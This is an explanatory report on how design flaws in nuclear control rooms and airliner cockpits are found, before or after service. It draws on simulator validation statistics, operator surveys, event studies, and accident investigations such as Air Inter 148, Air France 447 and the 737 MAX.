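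Those who stress unpredictability reply that flaws look more obvious after an accident than they did before. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook examine this hindsight bias, which leads people who know an outcome to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Their first case dates from 1796, when the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his assistant because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Friedrich Bessel, later studied the case and identified systematic factors behind such differences. An investigator who already knows which light misled a crew can easily find the design rule that was broken. But the designer had many rules to follow, and breaking any one of them would usually have done no harm, as with the badly ordered heater switches at Three Mile Island.

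Designers can also miss flaws because the guidance they have is poor or does not yet cover them. Carroll writes that early software guidelines drew on experiments with students instead of programmers and 50-line programs instead of business systems, and that specialists in industry found the guidelines frustrating to use. New rules tend to follow accidents, so a flaw that was hard to foresee the first time is considered poor practice if it is repeated. It is therefore unfair to judge a design by guidance published after it was completed.

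*Approaching Unanticipated Consequences* (2023) repeats an earlier finding that innovators lack reliable methods for anticipating undesirable effects. This gives some support to pessimism about prediction in general, but the paper is about software's effects on society, business and the environment, which are much harder to predict than whether an operator can read a gauge.

The two sides often have different flaws in mind. A light that shows the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's position was avoidable by any reasonable standard. The free flight dilemma was not obvious, but people could find it by looking. Designers may be unable to predict the habits that a crew will form over several years with a new kind of display. The two sides still disagree about how many flaws belong in each group, and examples chosen from famous accidents are not enough to settle the question.

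A better test would start with a sample of flaws that operators had found in many control rooms, including rooms that never had an accident. Without knowing what each flaw had led to, reviewers would check whether it broke guidance published before the design was fixed, and whether a walkthrough with operators or a simple simulator scenario would have exposed it. If poor practice is the main cause, most of the flaws would have broken the guidance or been exposed by one of those methods, and projects that followed the guidance and involved operators early would have far fewer flaws left to find. If unpredictability is the main cause, careful projects would have nearly as many flaws as careless ones. The flaws in careful projects would be more common in new kinds of control room than in copies of old ones, and would keep appearing for months or years as crews changed how they worked.

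Designers could make it easier to compare expected and actual use by writing down, before start-up, how they expect operators to use each display. The closest thing so far to a test of better design practice is Malone and colleagues' comparison of the control room at Three Mile Island with those at Calvert Cliffs and Oconee. It supports the case for better practice, at least on hidden displays. But it covers only three control rooms of the same age, and designers can use a mock-up and a tape measure to check whether a console blocks an operator's view of a gauge.

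## What do simulator trials catch, and what appears only in service?

Testers can use a mock-up and a tape measure to check whether an operator will see a gauge. To learn how a crew will handle a fault that develops over an hour, they need a simulator with displays that respond to the crew's actions as the real plant's would. The nuclear industry's main trial of this kind is integrated system validation, which takes place when the control room design is nearly complete.

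### The last big test before start-up

Under the NRC's review manual, a company seeking approval for a design first checks on paper that the interface contains every alarm, display and control that the task analysis called for. It also checks each of them against human factors guidelines. An interface can pass both checks and still be too slow or confusing for a crew in an emergency, so the company then tests it with people.

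A control room may have thousands of displays and controls, too many to try one by one, so testers start by choosing a sample of scenarios that will exercise the important ones. The sample should include start-up, shutdown, refuelling, accidents of different sizes, and failures of the instruments and screens. It should also cover tasks that caused trouble at earlier plants and conditions in which people perform badly, such as a quiet period that ends in a rush of alarms.

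Some scenarios should go beyond what the procedures cover. For example, a tube in a steam generator can break and leak radioactive water into the separate supply that drives the turbine. Radiation monitors normally reveal the leak. If the monitors have also failed, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and level, which could have other causes. The NRC warns applicants against filling the sample of scenarios with textbook accidents or ones they expect crews to pass.

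Testers script each scenario so that every crew faces the same events. The script sets out the plant's starting state, when each failure happens, and what test staff will say when they play people elsewhere in the plant. The simulator has to reproduce the noise and lighting of the real control room and the delay before readings reach the screen.

The crews must come from outside the design team and should resemble the plant's staff in age and experience. Testers may not pick the best performers. The crews train until their performance stops improving, but not on the test scenarios. Each crew then runs a similar range of scenarios in a varied order. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, because random assignment evens out differences between crews only when there are many crews. It sets no minimum number of crews.

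During the trial, testers record how the plant behaves and whether the operators carry out each necessary task correctly and in time. They also measure workload, situation awareness, and the time operators spend finding and arranging screens. The applicant has to state in advance what result is acceptable on each measure and why. For example, an engineering calculation may show how soon someone must start a pump. If there is no calculation, the applicant can use results from existing control rooms or expert judgement. The applicant also has to say which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help to explain why a crew struggled.

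When crews miss a criterion, the applicant records a discrepancy. If that criterion decides whether the design passes, the applicant should resolve the discrepancy before the design is accepted. It can leave a less serious discrepancy unresolved if it can justify doing so, but it has to consider whether several small ones could together cause a serious problem. Corrections can introduce new flaws, so the applicant should normally check each one with the method that found the original fault.

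The applicant also has to document the limits of the trial. One limit the NRC mentions is that a simulator may lack any conflict between production and safety, since shutting down a simulated reactor doesn't cost the owner money as a real shutdown would. Operators may also try harder because they know people are watching, or give the answers they think the testers want.

In *Integrated System Validation*, O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) wrote that a simulator trial can predict real performance only if the test set-up represents the real system well, the measures represent performance well, and the test design and statistics are sound. With only a handful of crews, the statistics are especially weak.

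### What ten successful crews prove

If ten crews each have an independent probability p of failing a scenario, the probability that all ten succeed is (1 − p)¹⁰. Ten successes would not be surprising even in a control room where one crew in ten fails, because the probability of that result is 35%.

When all n crews in a simulator trial succeed, statisticians usually take the highest failure rate compatible with that result to be the rate p at which it would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives this 95% upper bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten crews, it is about 26%.

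| Crews, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that at least one crew would fail if the true rate were 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 23% |
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 14% | 64% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |

Bringing the bound down to 1% would take 299 crews, far more than any plant has.

Running more scenarios does not solve the problem. If ten crews each succeed in 30 scenarios, the testers have 300 successes but only ten for each scenario. They could treat the 300 as one sample only if the results were independent and the scenarios were a random selection of what the plant will face, but testers choose scenarios deliberately. The bound also does not cover untested situations, which include most of the possible combinations of faults.

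A trial with ten crews may provide less evidence than ten independent tests would. If the same instructor taught all ten and happened to stress the right gauge, they might all pass a scenario that later crews would fail.

The calculation uses only whether each crew passed, but testers also know how quickly the crews acted. If ten crews have ten minutes to act and all finish within three, the result is more reassuring than if they all finish with seconds to spare. Testers can also draw on experience with similar control rooms, so the NRC asks for logical as well as statistical grounds for accepting a design. It also asks for a margin of error because performance may vary more in the real plant. But ten quick successes are weak evidence about the rare crew that misdiagnoses the fault and never takes the right action.

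Trials with ten crews, like the small usability tests Carroll describes, are much better at finding common flaws than at ruling out rare ones.

### Early trials and late ones

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, held a workshop on these trials in 2015 and published the papers in *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017). John O'Hara, who co-wrote both the NRC manual and the 1997 study, reported that companies were still unsure how many scenarios to run, what to measure, and how to set pass criteria for qualities such as situation awareness. The NRC's validation criteria dated from 1997, and the agency had updated them since without new research.

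O'Hara considered several alternatives to a single test at the end. In a phased approach, crews validate the design at several points as it develops, as they did for Japan's APWR and South Korea's APR1400 reactors. Designers like this because it reduces the risk of finding a serious problem when the design is almost finished. O'Hara thought it might make sense for regulators too, since people are more likely to find an effective solution to a problem if they identify it early.

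Early trials, however, use up crews, because the NRC excludes participants in earlier evaluations from the final trial. Suppose a project has access to 12 crews. If all 12 try the finished design and succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is 22%. If four crews take part at each of three stages, only the last four test the finished design, and their success leaves an upper bound of 53%. But a flaw that misleads half of all crews has a 94% chance of misleading at least one of the first four, when designers can still correct it cheaply.

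The NRC also recommends testing throughout the design process, but it treats early tests as part of the design work and uses "validation" only for checking that the design meets its final requirements. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether early results should count towards approval. NEA's proceedings list some problems to solve before early results can count, such as how to combine results from different stages and how to ensure that an early trial tests the design against a requirement instead of just helping designers explore options.

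A project with few crews available for trials would do best to run small early trials to find flaws and save most of the crews for testing the finished design. It would still learn some things only after start-up, as did plants that had tested their control rooms extensively.

### France's N4 reactors

Experience in service can overturn a reasonable design choice, as it did at EDF, the electricity company that runs France's nuclear plants. In 1972, EDF based the control room for its 900-megawatt reactors on those in its fossil-fuelled power stations. Operators had a main desk for normal running and a panel behind it for start-ups and accidents, a layout they knew and liked. But in a nuclear plant, the desk had to be very large, and operators had to go back and forth between desk and panel during start-ups and disturbances. EDF dropped this layout in its next series of reactors.

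After Three Mile Island, EDF began work on a computerised control room for its new N4 reactors at Chooz and Civaux. *La salle de commande du palier N4*, by Peyrouton, Guillas and Nougaret, describes how it works. Operators use computer workstations for everything from routine running to accidents, and turn to a conventional panel only if the computers are unavailable. The screens show the actual state of a valve or pump instead of the operator's command, which avoids the fault in the relief valve light at Three Mile Island. Procedures appear as interactive flow charts that include the necessary readings and controls. The computer can check the operator's choices, but the operator can overrule it, and the screen then marks the forced step in red.

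EDF decided that a static mock-up would not be enough to test such an unfamiliar design. It connected the new workstations to a computer model of an existing 1,300-megawatt plant so that crews could try the interface long before an N4 reactor was running. Between 1987 and 1996 it held five simulator campaigns. The scenarios ranged from cold shutdown to full power and included accidents, night work and a switch to the conventional panel after a computer failure. EDF then ran four rounds of evaluation at the two sites between 1996 and 2001, and observed crews handling simulated accidents from 2000 to 2002.

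When the account was written, the reactors had accumulated more than 20 reactor-years of operation, and operators liked the main features of the control room. They valued working sitting down, with information and controls on the same screen. They particularly liked the alarm pages, which explained each alarm and its likely causes and included the controls needed to deal with it. One of the most popular tools was a large wall diagram of the plant that everyone could see. It helped crews hand over between shifts and start to diagnose disturbances, and it let other staff check the state of the plant without interrupting the operators.

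Several things still needed correction:

- During shutdowns, equipment faults set off too many alarms.
- Operators had difficulty keeping an overall view of the plant and of how the step they were on served the purpose of the procedure.
- Some functions, including the recording of trends and the procedures for normal operation, were too inflexible.
- Shift handovers and periodic tests required operators to go through a large number of screens.

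The shutdown alarms may have been hard to reproduce on a simulator. In a real shutdown, maintenance workers take much of the equipment out of service, which probably explains many of the fault alarms. A simulator scenario lasting a few hours would not include weeks of this work. But EDF's 1,300-megawatt control rooms already filtered alarms to allow for shutdowns, so the company's designers knew that shutdowns needed special treatment.

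EDF had also expected screens to give operators a fragmented view, and installed the wall diagram to compensate. The diagram worked well, but operators still had trouble getting an overall view, so EDF added summary screens in 2001. It planned further changes from 2005, including more ways to suppress unnecessary alarms and better trend recordings and logs. It also planned to put on screen the remaining paper accident procedures, which covered periods when the reactor was open.

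Peyrouton and colleagues do not say which of the problems the simulator campaigns had already revealed. Some may have been known before start-up and left for later, so the list does not show how many flaws the trials missed. All three authors worked for EDF, which had chosen the design, and they concluded that experience had largely confirmed that choice. They give no error rates and do not compare crews' performance in the old and new rooms. An outside body, the French nuclear safety institute (IRSN), took part in the simulator evaluations, but the authors do not report its conclusions separately, so its involvement does not show that it agreed with EDF.

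### A Finnish control room after its first months

A nuclear unit with a fully digital control room entered service in Finland in spring 2023. That December, Koskinen, Laarni and colleagues surveyed its operators about the control room for *Initial Operating Experiences in a Digital Control Room* (2024). They based the 60-question survey on an earlier review of the room's interfaces, which they had done with two experienced trainers on the full-scale simulator. Of the unit's 30 operators, 26 completed the survey.

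The trainers said that human factors problems had emerged since commissioning that the validation tests had not addressed. Koskinen and colleagues do not list these problems individually. The operators were generally satisfied, but complained about a faulty camera system and the placement of the telephones. Some also wanted better alarm priorities and easier data retrieval. Validation had concentrated on incidents and accidents, but most shifts are uneventful. A badly placed telephone might not matter in a short trial but could be a daily nuisance in service.

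Earlier research had given reasons to expect more serious trouble, such as the keyhole effect, in which operators see only a small part of the plant at a time through their screens. The operators did not report this as a major problem. They had three large shared displays, and the plant had already added screens to their workstations because of operating experience, so it may have been a real risk before these changes. They also thought they could follow their colleagues' work, although nobody stood at a particular panel any more. The screens and procedures were in English while the crew spoke Finnish, but only a few operators thought this had caused misunderstandings.

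Operators could choose between paper and computer procedures, and they preferred paper. Koskinen and colleagues had not expected this, partly because a 2016 study had found that operators took fewer wrong actions with computer procedures. The operators had trained with paper, and found it easier to annotate and to navigate in long tasks. The computer versions sometimes failed to open or scroll, and they took up a screen that could have shown the state of the plant. The NRC manual mentions research in which people under stress often preferred the interface they knew.

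French operators had praised their computer procedures, but they used the paper version of an on-screen procedure only when the computers were unavailable, so their approval doesn't show which they would have chosen. The N4 procedures were also much more closely tied to the controls, so the two groups may have been judging quite different products. A simulator trial could have caught the scrolling fault, but testers would have had to give crews both versions and wait to see which one they settled on.

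The survey measured operators' opinions less than a year after the unit entered service. Operators can report a misplaced telephone but not something they never noticed, so a favourable answer about situation awareness is weak evidence that they have it. Their answers also varied widely on some questions. Koskinen and colleagues recommended interviews and simulator experiments to find out how crews keep track of the plant and how much effort it takes to use the screens.

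But a larger simulator trial would have needed operators from outside the unit. The room has workstations for a reactor operator, a turbine operator and a shift supervisor, so 30 operators would make at most ten crews of three. If all ten had passed a scenario, the upper bound on the failure rate would still have been 26%.

### Reported events in China

Event reports cover mistakes with real consequences, which surveys of satisfied operators may miss. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, studied 59 events that several Chinese plants reported between 2021 and 2025. Two analysts read each report and decided whether it involved an interface problem, such as a misleading symbol or a confusing layout. They also decided whether it involved a procedural problem, which could be a skipped step or a fault in the procedure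 itself.

Xiao and colleagues count interface problems in 22 of 59 events, or 37.3%. Their abstract gives the share as 42.6% "of all events", but that figure corresponds to 20 of 47 events in the less serious of the two classes they studied. Even the 47 is doubtful, because the yearly counts for that class add up to 50, which together with the nine more serious events makes the full 59. With 50 as the denominator, the share for the less serious class is 40%.

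They also looked at whether interface problems and procedural problems occurred together.

| | Procedural problem | No procedural problem | Share with a procedural problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface problem | 19 | 3 | 86% |
| No interface problem | 27 | 10 | 73% |

The odds of a procedural problem were 19 to 3 when the interface was involved and 27 to 10 when it was not, an odds ratio of 2.35 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 9.68, p = 0.24). The data are therefore compatible with interface problems cutting the odds nearly in half or raising them almost tenfold. The share of events with a procedural problem was only about 18% higher, in relative terms, when the interface was involved. The abstract confuses odds with likelihood when it describes the result as more than doubling the likelihood of a procedural deviation.

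The reports are also a biased sample. When operators quickly resolve their confusion, they usually have nothing to report, so Xiao and colleagues treat their counts as a lower limit on how often interfaces cause difficulty. The same bias could exaggerate the link between display problems and procedural problems. If a confusing display generates a report only when someone takes a wrong step, almost every reported display problem will also involve a procedural one, even if most encounters with the display were harmless.

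The figures also can't show whether digital control rooms are more dangerous than older ones, because the study has no comparison group of analogue control rooms and some of the events arose outside the main control room. In the less serious class, interface problems rose from none of three events in 2021 to six of 11 in 2025, but with so few events each year, a few reports could change the trend. The researchers caution against concluding that digitalisation caused the rise.

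Xiao and colleagues also ran an experiment in which six graduate students checked readings on a simulator with deliberately confusing names and layouts. The students made 22 errors in 518 checks. Six were confusions, such as mistaking one system for another with a similar name. The researchers consider this evidence that interface flaws cause errors, but they describe no comparison with a clearer version of the same screens, so we can't tell how many errors the students would have made with clearer screens.

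The individual cases are more informative than the statistics. One operator took the symbol "O" on a display to mean that a valve was closed, when it meant open. A newly assigned operator chose the wrong button from a tightly packed group. In a third event, a procedure used an outdated name for a piece of equipment, and the cabinets the operator had to search looked alike. A trial with new operators could well have exposed the symbol and the crowded buttons before start-up. But if the plant renamed the equipment after start-up, no earlier trial could have caught the mismatch, because the procedure was still correct then.

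## What did cockpit automation reveal once airlines flew it?

Airlines fly hundreds of copies of the same cockpit, so thousands of pilots encounter a confusing display within a few years, whereas one in a single nuclear control room may mislead a few dozen operators. When a plane crashes, its flight recorders also preserve much of the evidence. Many of the flaws found this way came with "glass cockpits", which from the early 1980s replaced most dials with computer screens and had autopilots that could fly most of a route. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reports that their arrival at first led to a spate of accidents in which automation played a part.

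### Air Inter 148: two descent modes in one window

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The captain had flown the A320 for about 160 hours and the co-pilot for about 60.

The crew had changed their plans to avoid a delay and accepted a short cut from the controller, which left them little time to prepare. The captain calculated that they needed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. On the A320, pilots could set the autopilot to descend at a chosen angle or vertical speed. They used the same knob and window for both, and switched between the two modes with a separate button. The window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33". The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute. RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*,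 a university research group's summary of the accident, gives the normal rate as 800 feet a minute.

The flight recorder had not stored the autopilot's mode, so the French Commission of Investigation had to infer it from the aircraft's movements (*Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile*, 1993). The autopilot starts easing the nose up shortly before it reaches its target. In vertical speed mode, with a target of 3,300 feet a minute, it should have started at 2,250. In angle mode, it would have started at about 1,965, even with the steepest angle a pilot could select. The recording showed the change at about 2,250, so the autopilot was very probably in vertical speed mode.

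The investigators could not establish why the plane descended so steeply. The pilots may have forgotten to press the mode button, pressed it badly or set the wrong number. The investigators considered a fault in the panel possible but very unlikely. Neither pilot noticed the steep descent, which lasted just under a minute.

The pilots had several chances to notice the mistake, but most were easy to miss. The letters naming the mode were a third the size of the digits. Airbus taught pilots to check every selection on the main flight display, but that display did not show the selected angle or vertical speed. It put a white box around a new mode for ten seconds, but a pilot had to look almost straight at the mode to read it. The vertical speed needle stopped at 2,000 feet a minute. Beyond that, the pilots had to read a number, which had probably been amber for the last 40 seconds. Both pilots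 were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The captain noticed that the aircraft was gaining speed and extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before the crash, apparently without asking why it was speeding up.

According to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the crash, the design was based on the assumption that crews would monitor the autopilot's mode and the rate of descent. Pilots had tested the cockpit thoroughly by the standards of the time. Four crews made 50 real flights and 20 simulator flights to show that two people could manage the aircraft. Observers recorded 81 errors on the real flights and judged that changing the procedures or the aircraft could have prevented 12. None of the errors suggested that the design confused pilots about the autopilot's modes, but the surviving records do not show for certain which modes the crews used.

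The Commission of Investigation thought these tests focused too much on justifying a two-pilot crew, then a contentious subject. They also relied on the first impressions of test pilots, who know an aircraft better than airline pilots do and use it for a different purpose. Some errors appear only while pilots get used to a new design. The commission cited an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours to understand the limits of what they know about a highly automated aircraft. In an international database, accidents were most common among pilots with about 250 hours on their type of aircraft. That figure is only suggestive, because the commission did not say how many pilots had that many hours.

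The commission also criticised the way the authorities treated faults that would trigger no alarm. One such fault would send the autopilot a different descent target from the one the pilot had set. Test crews found it easy to detect and correct, so the authorities classed its effects as minor above 400 feet. But calling the fault "detectable" treats the chance of a crew missing it as zero, although missing it would probably destroy the aircraft. Test crews were not supposed to know in advance that the fault was coming, but the commission noted that this rule was not really followed in practice.

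Airbus later added two digits to the window, so it showed a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-3300". In its *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface*, the commission asked for the target to appear on the main flight display and for certification rules that took account of likely human error. But it could not prove that the design caused the crash. The pilots had communicated badly and skipped required checks, and Air Inter had not fitted the aircraft with a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets too close to the ground.

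### Sarter and Woods's studies of surprised pilots

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied pilots' misunderstandings of flight automation in the same period. For *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), they tested 20 airline pilots on a Boeing 737-300 simulator. In one test, the pilots had to abandon a take-off at 40 knots while the automatic throttle was on. At that speed, if a pilot pulled the levers back, the automatic throttle would push them forward again unless the pilot disconnected it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not disconnect it.

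Sarter and Woods then surveyed 167 A320 pilots about times when the automation had surprised them, and published the results in 1997. In a second study, published in 2000, 18 A320 pilots flew a complete simulated flight with events that tested their understanding of the automation. The pilots still made mode errors. They also often stepped in late, or not at all, when the automation did something they did not want. Sarter and Woods suggested that this was because the A320's automation did more on its own and its functions were more closely linked, so one action by the pilot could affect other functions.

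For *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 pilots during an hour in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at the display showing which mode the automation was in. They often failed to check a mode they had just selected or to notice when the automation changed it. Sometimes they looked at the mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

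The simulator studies were small, and the researchers chose events that were likely to cause trouble, so the studies do not show how often pilots make these errors on ordinary flights. But the researchers found similar problems in aircraft from two manufacturers, which makes it hard to blame one badly designed panel. The eye-tracking results also undermine the assumption behind the A320's design that pilots will check the mode display after each selection.

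### Air France 447: a stall warning that stopped and came back

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the automatic protections that normally keep the aircraft from stalling stopped working. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The pilot at the controls raised the nose sharply, and in less than a minute the aircraft was outside the range of conditions in which it could fly safely.

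A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The A330's stall warning depended on the measured angle of attack, but the computers rejected that measurement whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The designers presumably did not expect an airliner to fly that slowly.

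As Air France 447 fell, its angle of attack rose to about 40 degrees and its measured speed dropped below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice he then raised the nose, which was the wrong response, and the warning stopped.

The warning's stopping and starting can't explain how the aircraft came to stall, because the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it first cut out, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The BEA thought the stopping and starting might have made it much harder for the captain to understand the situation when he returned, but that by then it was probably too late to recover the aircraft.

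The displays did not help much either. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but they displayed no message about it. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, in messages that changed quickly. The bars on the main display that guide the pilot's movements disappeared and came back several times, and may have encouraged him to keep the nose up. No cockpit display showed the angle of attack.

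Airbus, Air France and the authorities already knew that ice could block the probes. They expected pilots to recognise the loss of airspeed quickly and use a procedure for setting a safe nose angle and engine thrust. But in earlier incidents crews had repeatedly failed to use the procedure, and some had taken the stall warning for a false alarm. Because those flights had ended safely, the companies and authorities concentrated on improving the probes. The two co-pilots had never practised the procedure at high altitude. They had trained for stalls in a simulator at low altitude, and had known what was coming.

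Air France had fitted a new type of probe to the first of its aircraft two days before the accident. European regulators made better probes compulsory later in 2009. The BEA issued 41 recommendations, which, according to the magazine Flying, included more realistic simulator exercises and a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds. Better probes make the failure less likely, but pilots will still need training and clear displays if a different fault leaves them without airspeed readings.

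### The 737 MAX: testing the response without the alarms

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

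On 29 October 2018, Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. The crew also received alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down. The manuals did not describe MCAS, and the pilots did not know what was moving the tail. The captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

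Boeing had assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would notice the tail moving, oppose it with the controls, and if necessary switch off the motor that moves the tail, as an existing procedure required. Its test pilots tried this in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the tests had reproduced only the movement of the tail. They had left out the shaking column, the conflicting readings, and the sensor failure that would cause the movement. A US House of Representatives committee later reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

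The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor. But they had a third pilot in the cockpit, and their success shows only that some crews could carry out the assumed response.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots about the symptoms and remind them of the procedure. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines 302 shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died. Ethiopian investigators concentrated on MCAS in their final report. The NTSB and the BEA argued that the report should have paid more attention to the crew, who had left the engines at take-off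 power. Both points can be true, since the instructions issued after the first crash didn't ensure that a crew dealing with several alarms would follow them soon enough.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide. Before the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the control column. Pilots also had to train for these failures in a simulator.

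The A320's certifiers and Boeing both assumed that tests with a few prepared pilots could confirm how crews would respond. The MAX tests were worse in one respect, because they left out alerts that engineers could have predicted by tracing a failed sensor's connections to other systems.

### What the FAA's reviews found

You can't tell from individual accidents whether a problem is common across the fleet. After several crashes involving automation, the FAA set up a study with other authorities, manufacturers and airlines to examine how crews worked with modern cockpits. Its report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), made 51 recommendations. In aircraft from all the major manufacturers, the team found weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of the aircraft's situation. Pilots did not always understand the automation's modes and limits,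 or agree on when to use it. The team thought designers, trainers and regulators needed to know more about human performance.

In 2013, a later group of FAA and industry specialists published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, which combined accident and incident reports with observations from more than 9,000 ordinary flights. Pilots still confused modes and sometimes relied too heavily on automation, and some had trouble flying by hand. The group also found that pilots often handled equipment faults and unexpected events successfully. Accident reports rarely record those successes, so a review based only on accidents would have made both pilots and cockpits look worse than they were.

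Mode confusion was still occurring 17 years after the first review, which is discouraging, but neither review measured how much more or less common it had become. Airlines were also flying many of the same aircraft in 2013 as in 1996.

### How the rules now treat crew error

European regulators adopted a rule on cockpit design and crew error, CS 25.1302, in 2007. The American equivalent, 14 CFR 25.1302, took effect in 2013. Both require equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously and to let the crew intervene when necessary. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help the crew manage errors that designers can reasonably expect in service. Manufacturers can do this by preventing an error, making it easier to notice, or making its effects easier to reverse. The rules do not cover poor skill in flying by hand, recklessness or deliberate harm.

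A window that showed "-33" and "-3.3" for two different modes would be hard to justify under this rule. The rule might not have exposed the flaw in the A330's stall warning, because someone would first have had to imagine an airliner falling with a measured speed below 60 knots. It also came too late for the MAX, because Boeing had applied to certify the plane in 2012.

In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in response to the two MAX crashes. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a pilot's command, and how that system can fail. The Act also tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees who do certification work on its behalf.

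The Act also barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner after 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system distinguishes between warnings, cautions and less urgent advisories and helps the crew decide what to deal with first. The 737's system descends from a 1960s design and doesn't meet this requirement. Two versions of the 737 MAX, the 7 and the 10, were still uncertified at the deadline, so Congress exempted aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the Act became law.

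In return, it required the MAX to have an additional source of angle-of-attack information and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10 to add both to MAX aircraft already in service. As of 2026, the law requires an entirely new airliner to have a modern alerting system but lets the 737 keep its old one with these additions.

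A reasonable argument for the exemption is that pilots often move between versions of the 737, and a different alerting system on two of them could cause confusion. But the same argument can justify keeping an old design indefinitely. The two additions address the particular false alarms that distracted the MAX crews, while a full alerting system would also help crews set priorities during other failures.

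### Did newer cockpits become safer?

Despite these accidents, automated airliners have a very good safety record. Boeing's annual *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* gives the rate of fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft. The rate is roughly 0.9 per million departures for the first 737s, which entered service in 1968, and roughly 0.25 for the next generation, which gained flight management computers in the 1980s. It is less than 0.1 for the 737 generation of the late 1990s, which has screens for most instruments, and about 0.1 for the A320 family.

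Better engines, maintenance, airports, training and individual warning devices also contributed to this fall. In the five years before 1975, US airlines averaged 2.8 accidents a year in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground or water. Airlines then fitted ground proximity warnings, and from 1975 to 1989 the average was about one every two years, according to the FAA. Most of those aircraft still had conventional dials. Comparing old and new cockpits without accounting for such devices would overstate how much the screens improved safety.

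Comparing different generations of aircraft over the same years removes some of this problem. Airbus does this in its *Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*. Its third generation has screens and flight management computers. The fourth, which began with the A320, added computers that normally keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and angle. The fourth generation has a lower rate of fatal accidents than the third, and Airbus attributes much of the difference to fewer losses of control. Airbus has an interest in this result because it sells fourth-generation aircraft. Older aircraft also tend to pass to operators with less money, or to carry cargo, which could account for part of the gap. But Boeing's figures show a difference in the same direction, and both results would be hard to explain if newer cockpits did much harm.

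The early years of a new design look less reassuring. By the end of the Strasbourg investigation in late 1993, airlines had lost four A320s in fatal crashes: at an air show near Mulhouse in 1988, at Bangalore in 1990, near Strasbourg in 1992 and at Warsaw in 1993. The Commission of Investigation put the aircraft's total flying time at about 1.4 million hours, which is one fatal crash for every 350,000 hours. If an average flight lasts two hours, the family's long-run rate is about one for every 20 million hours. Four crashes are too few for a precise rate, and they had different causes, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a more than 50-fold difference. The MAX had its two crashes within 22 months of entering service.

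Some of this early risk comes from flaws that manufacturers later correct, such as the "-33" in the A320's window, and some comes from inexperience. If pilots do need about 800 hours to understand the limits of their knowledge, almost every pilot of a new type is still learning during its first year in service, however well the cockpit is designed. The available figures do not separate the two causes. Airlines can reduce the risk from inexperience by avoiding crews of two newcomers, like the one Air Inter assigned to the Strasbourg flight.

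## What have blackouts shown about grid control rooms?

Every power grid is different. Dispatchers at a grid company may be responsible for thousands of kilometres of lines, and they know the state of nearly all of them only through software. Large blackouts in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025 led to long investigations of what dispatchers knew and what they could do.

### How dispatchers see a network

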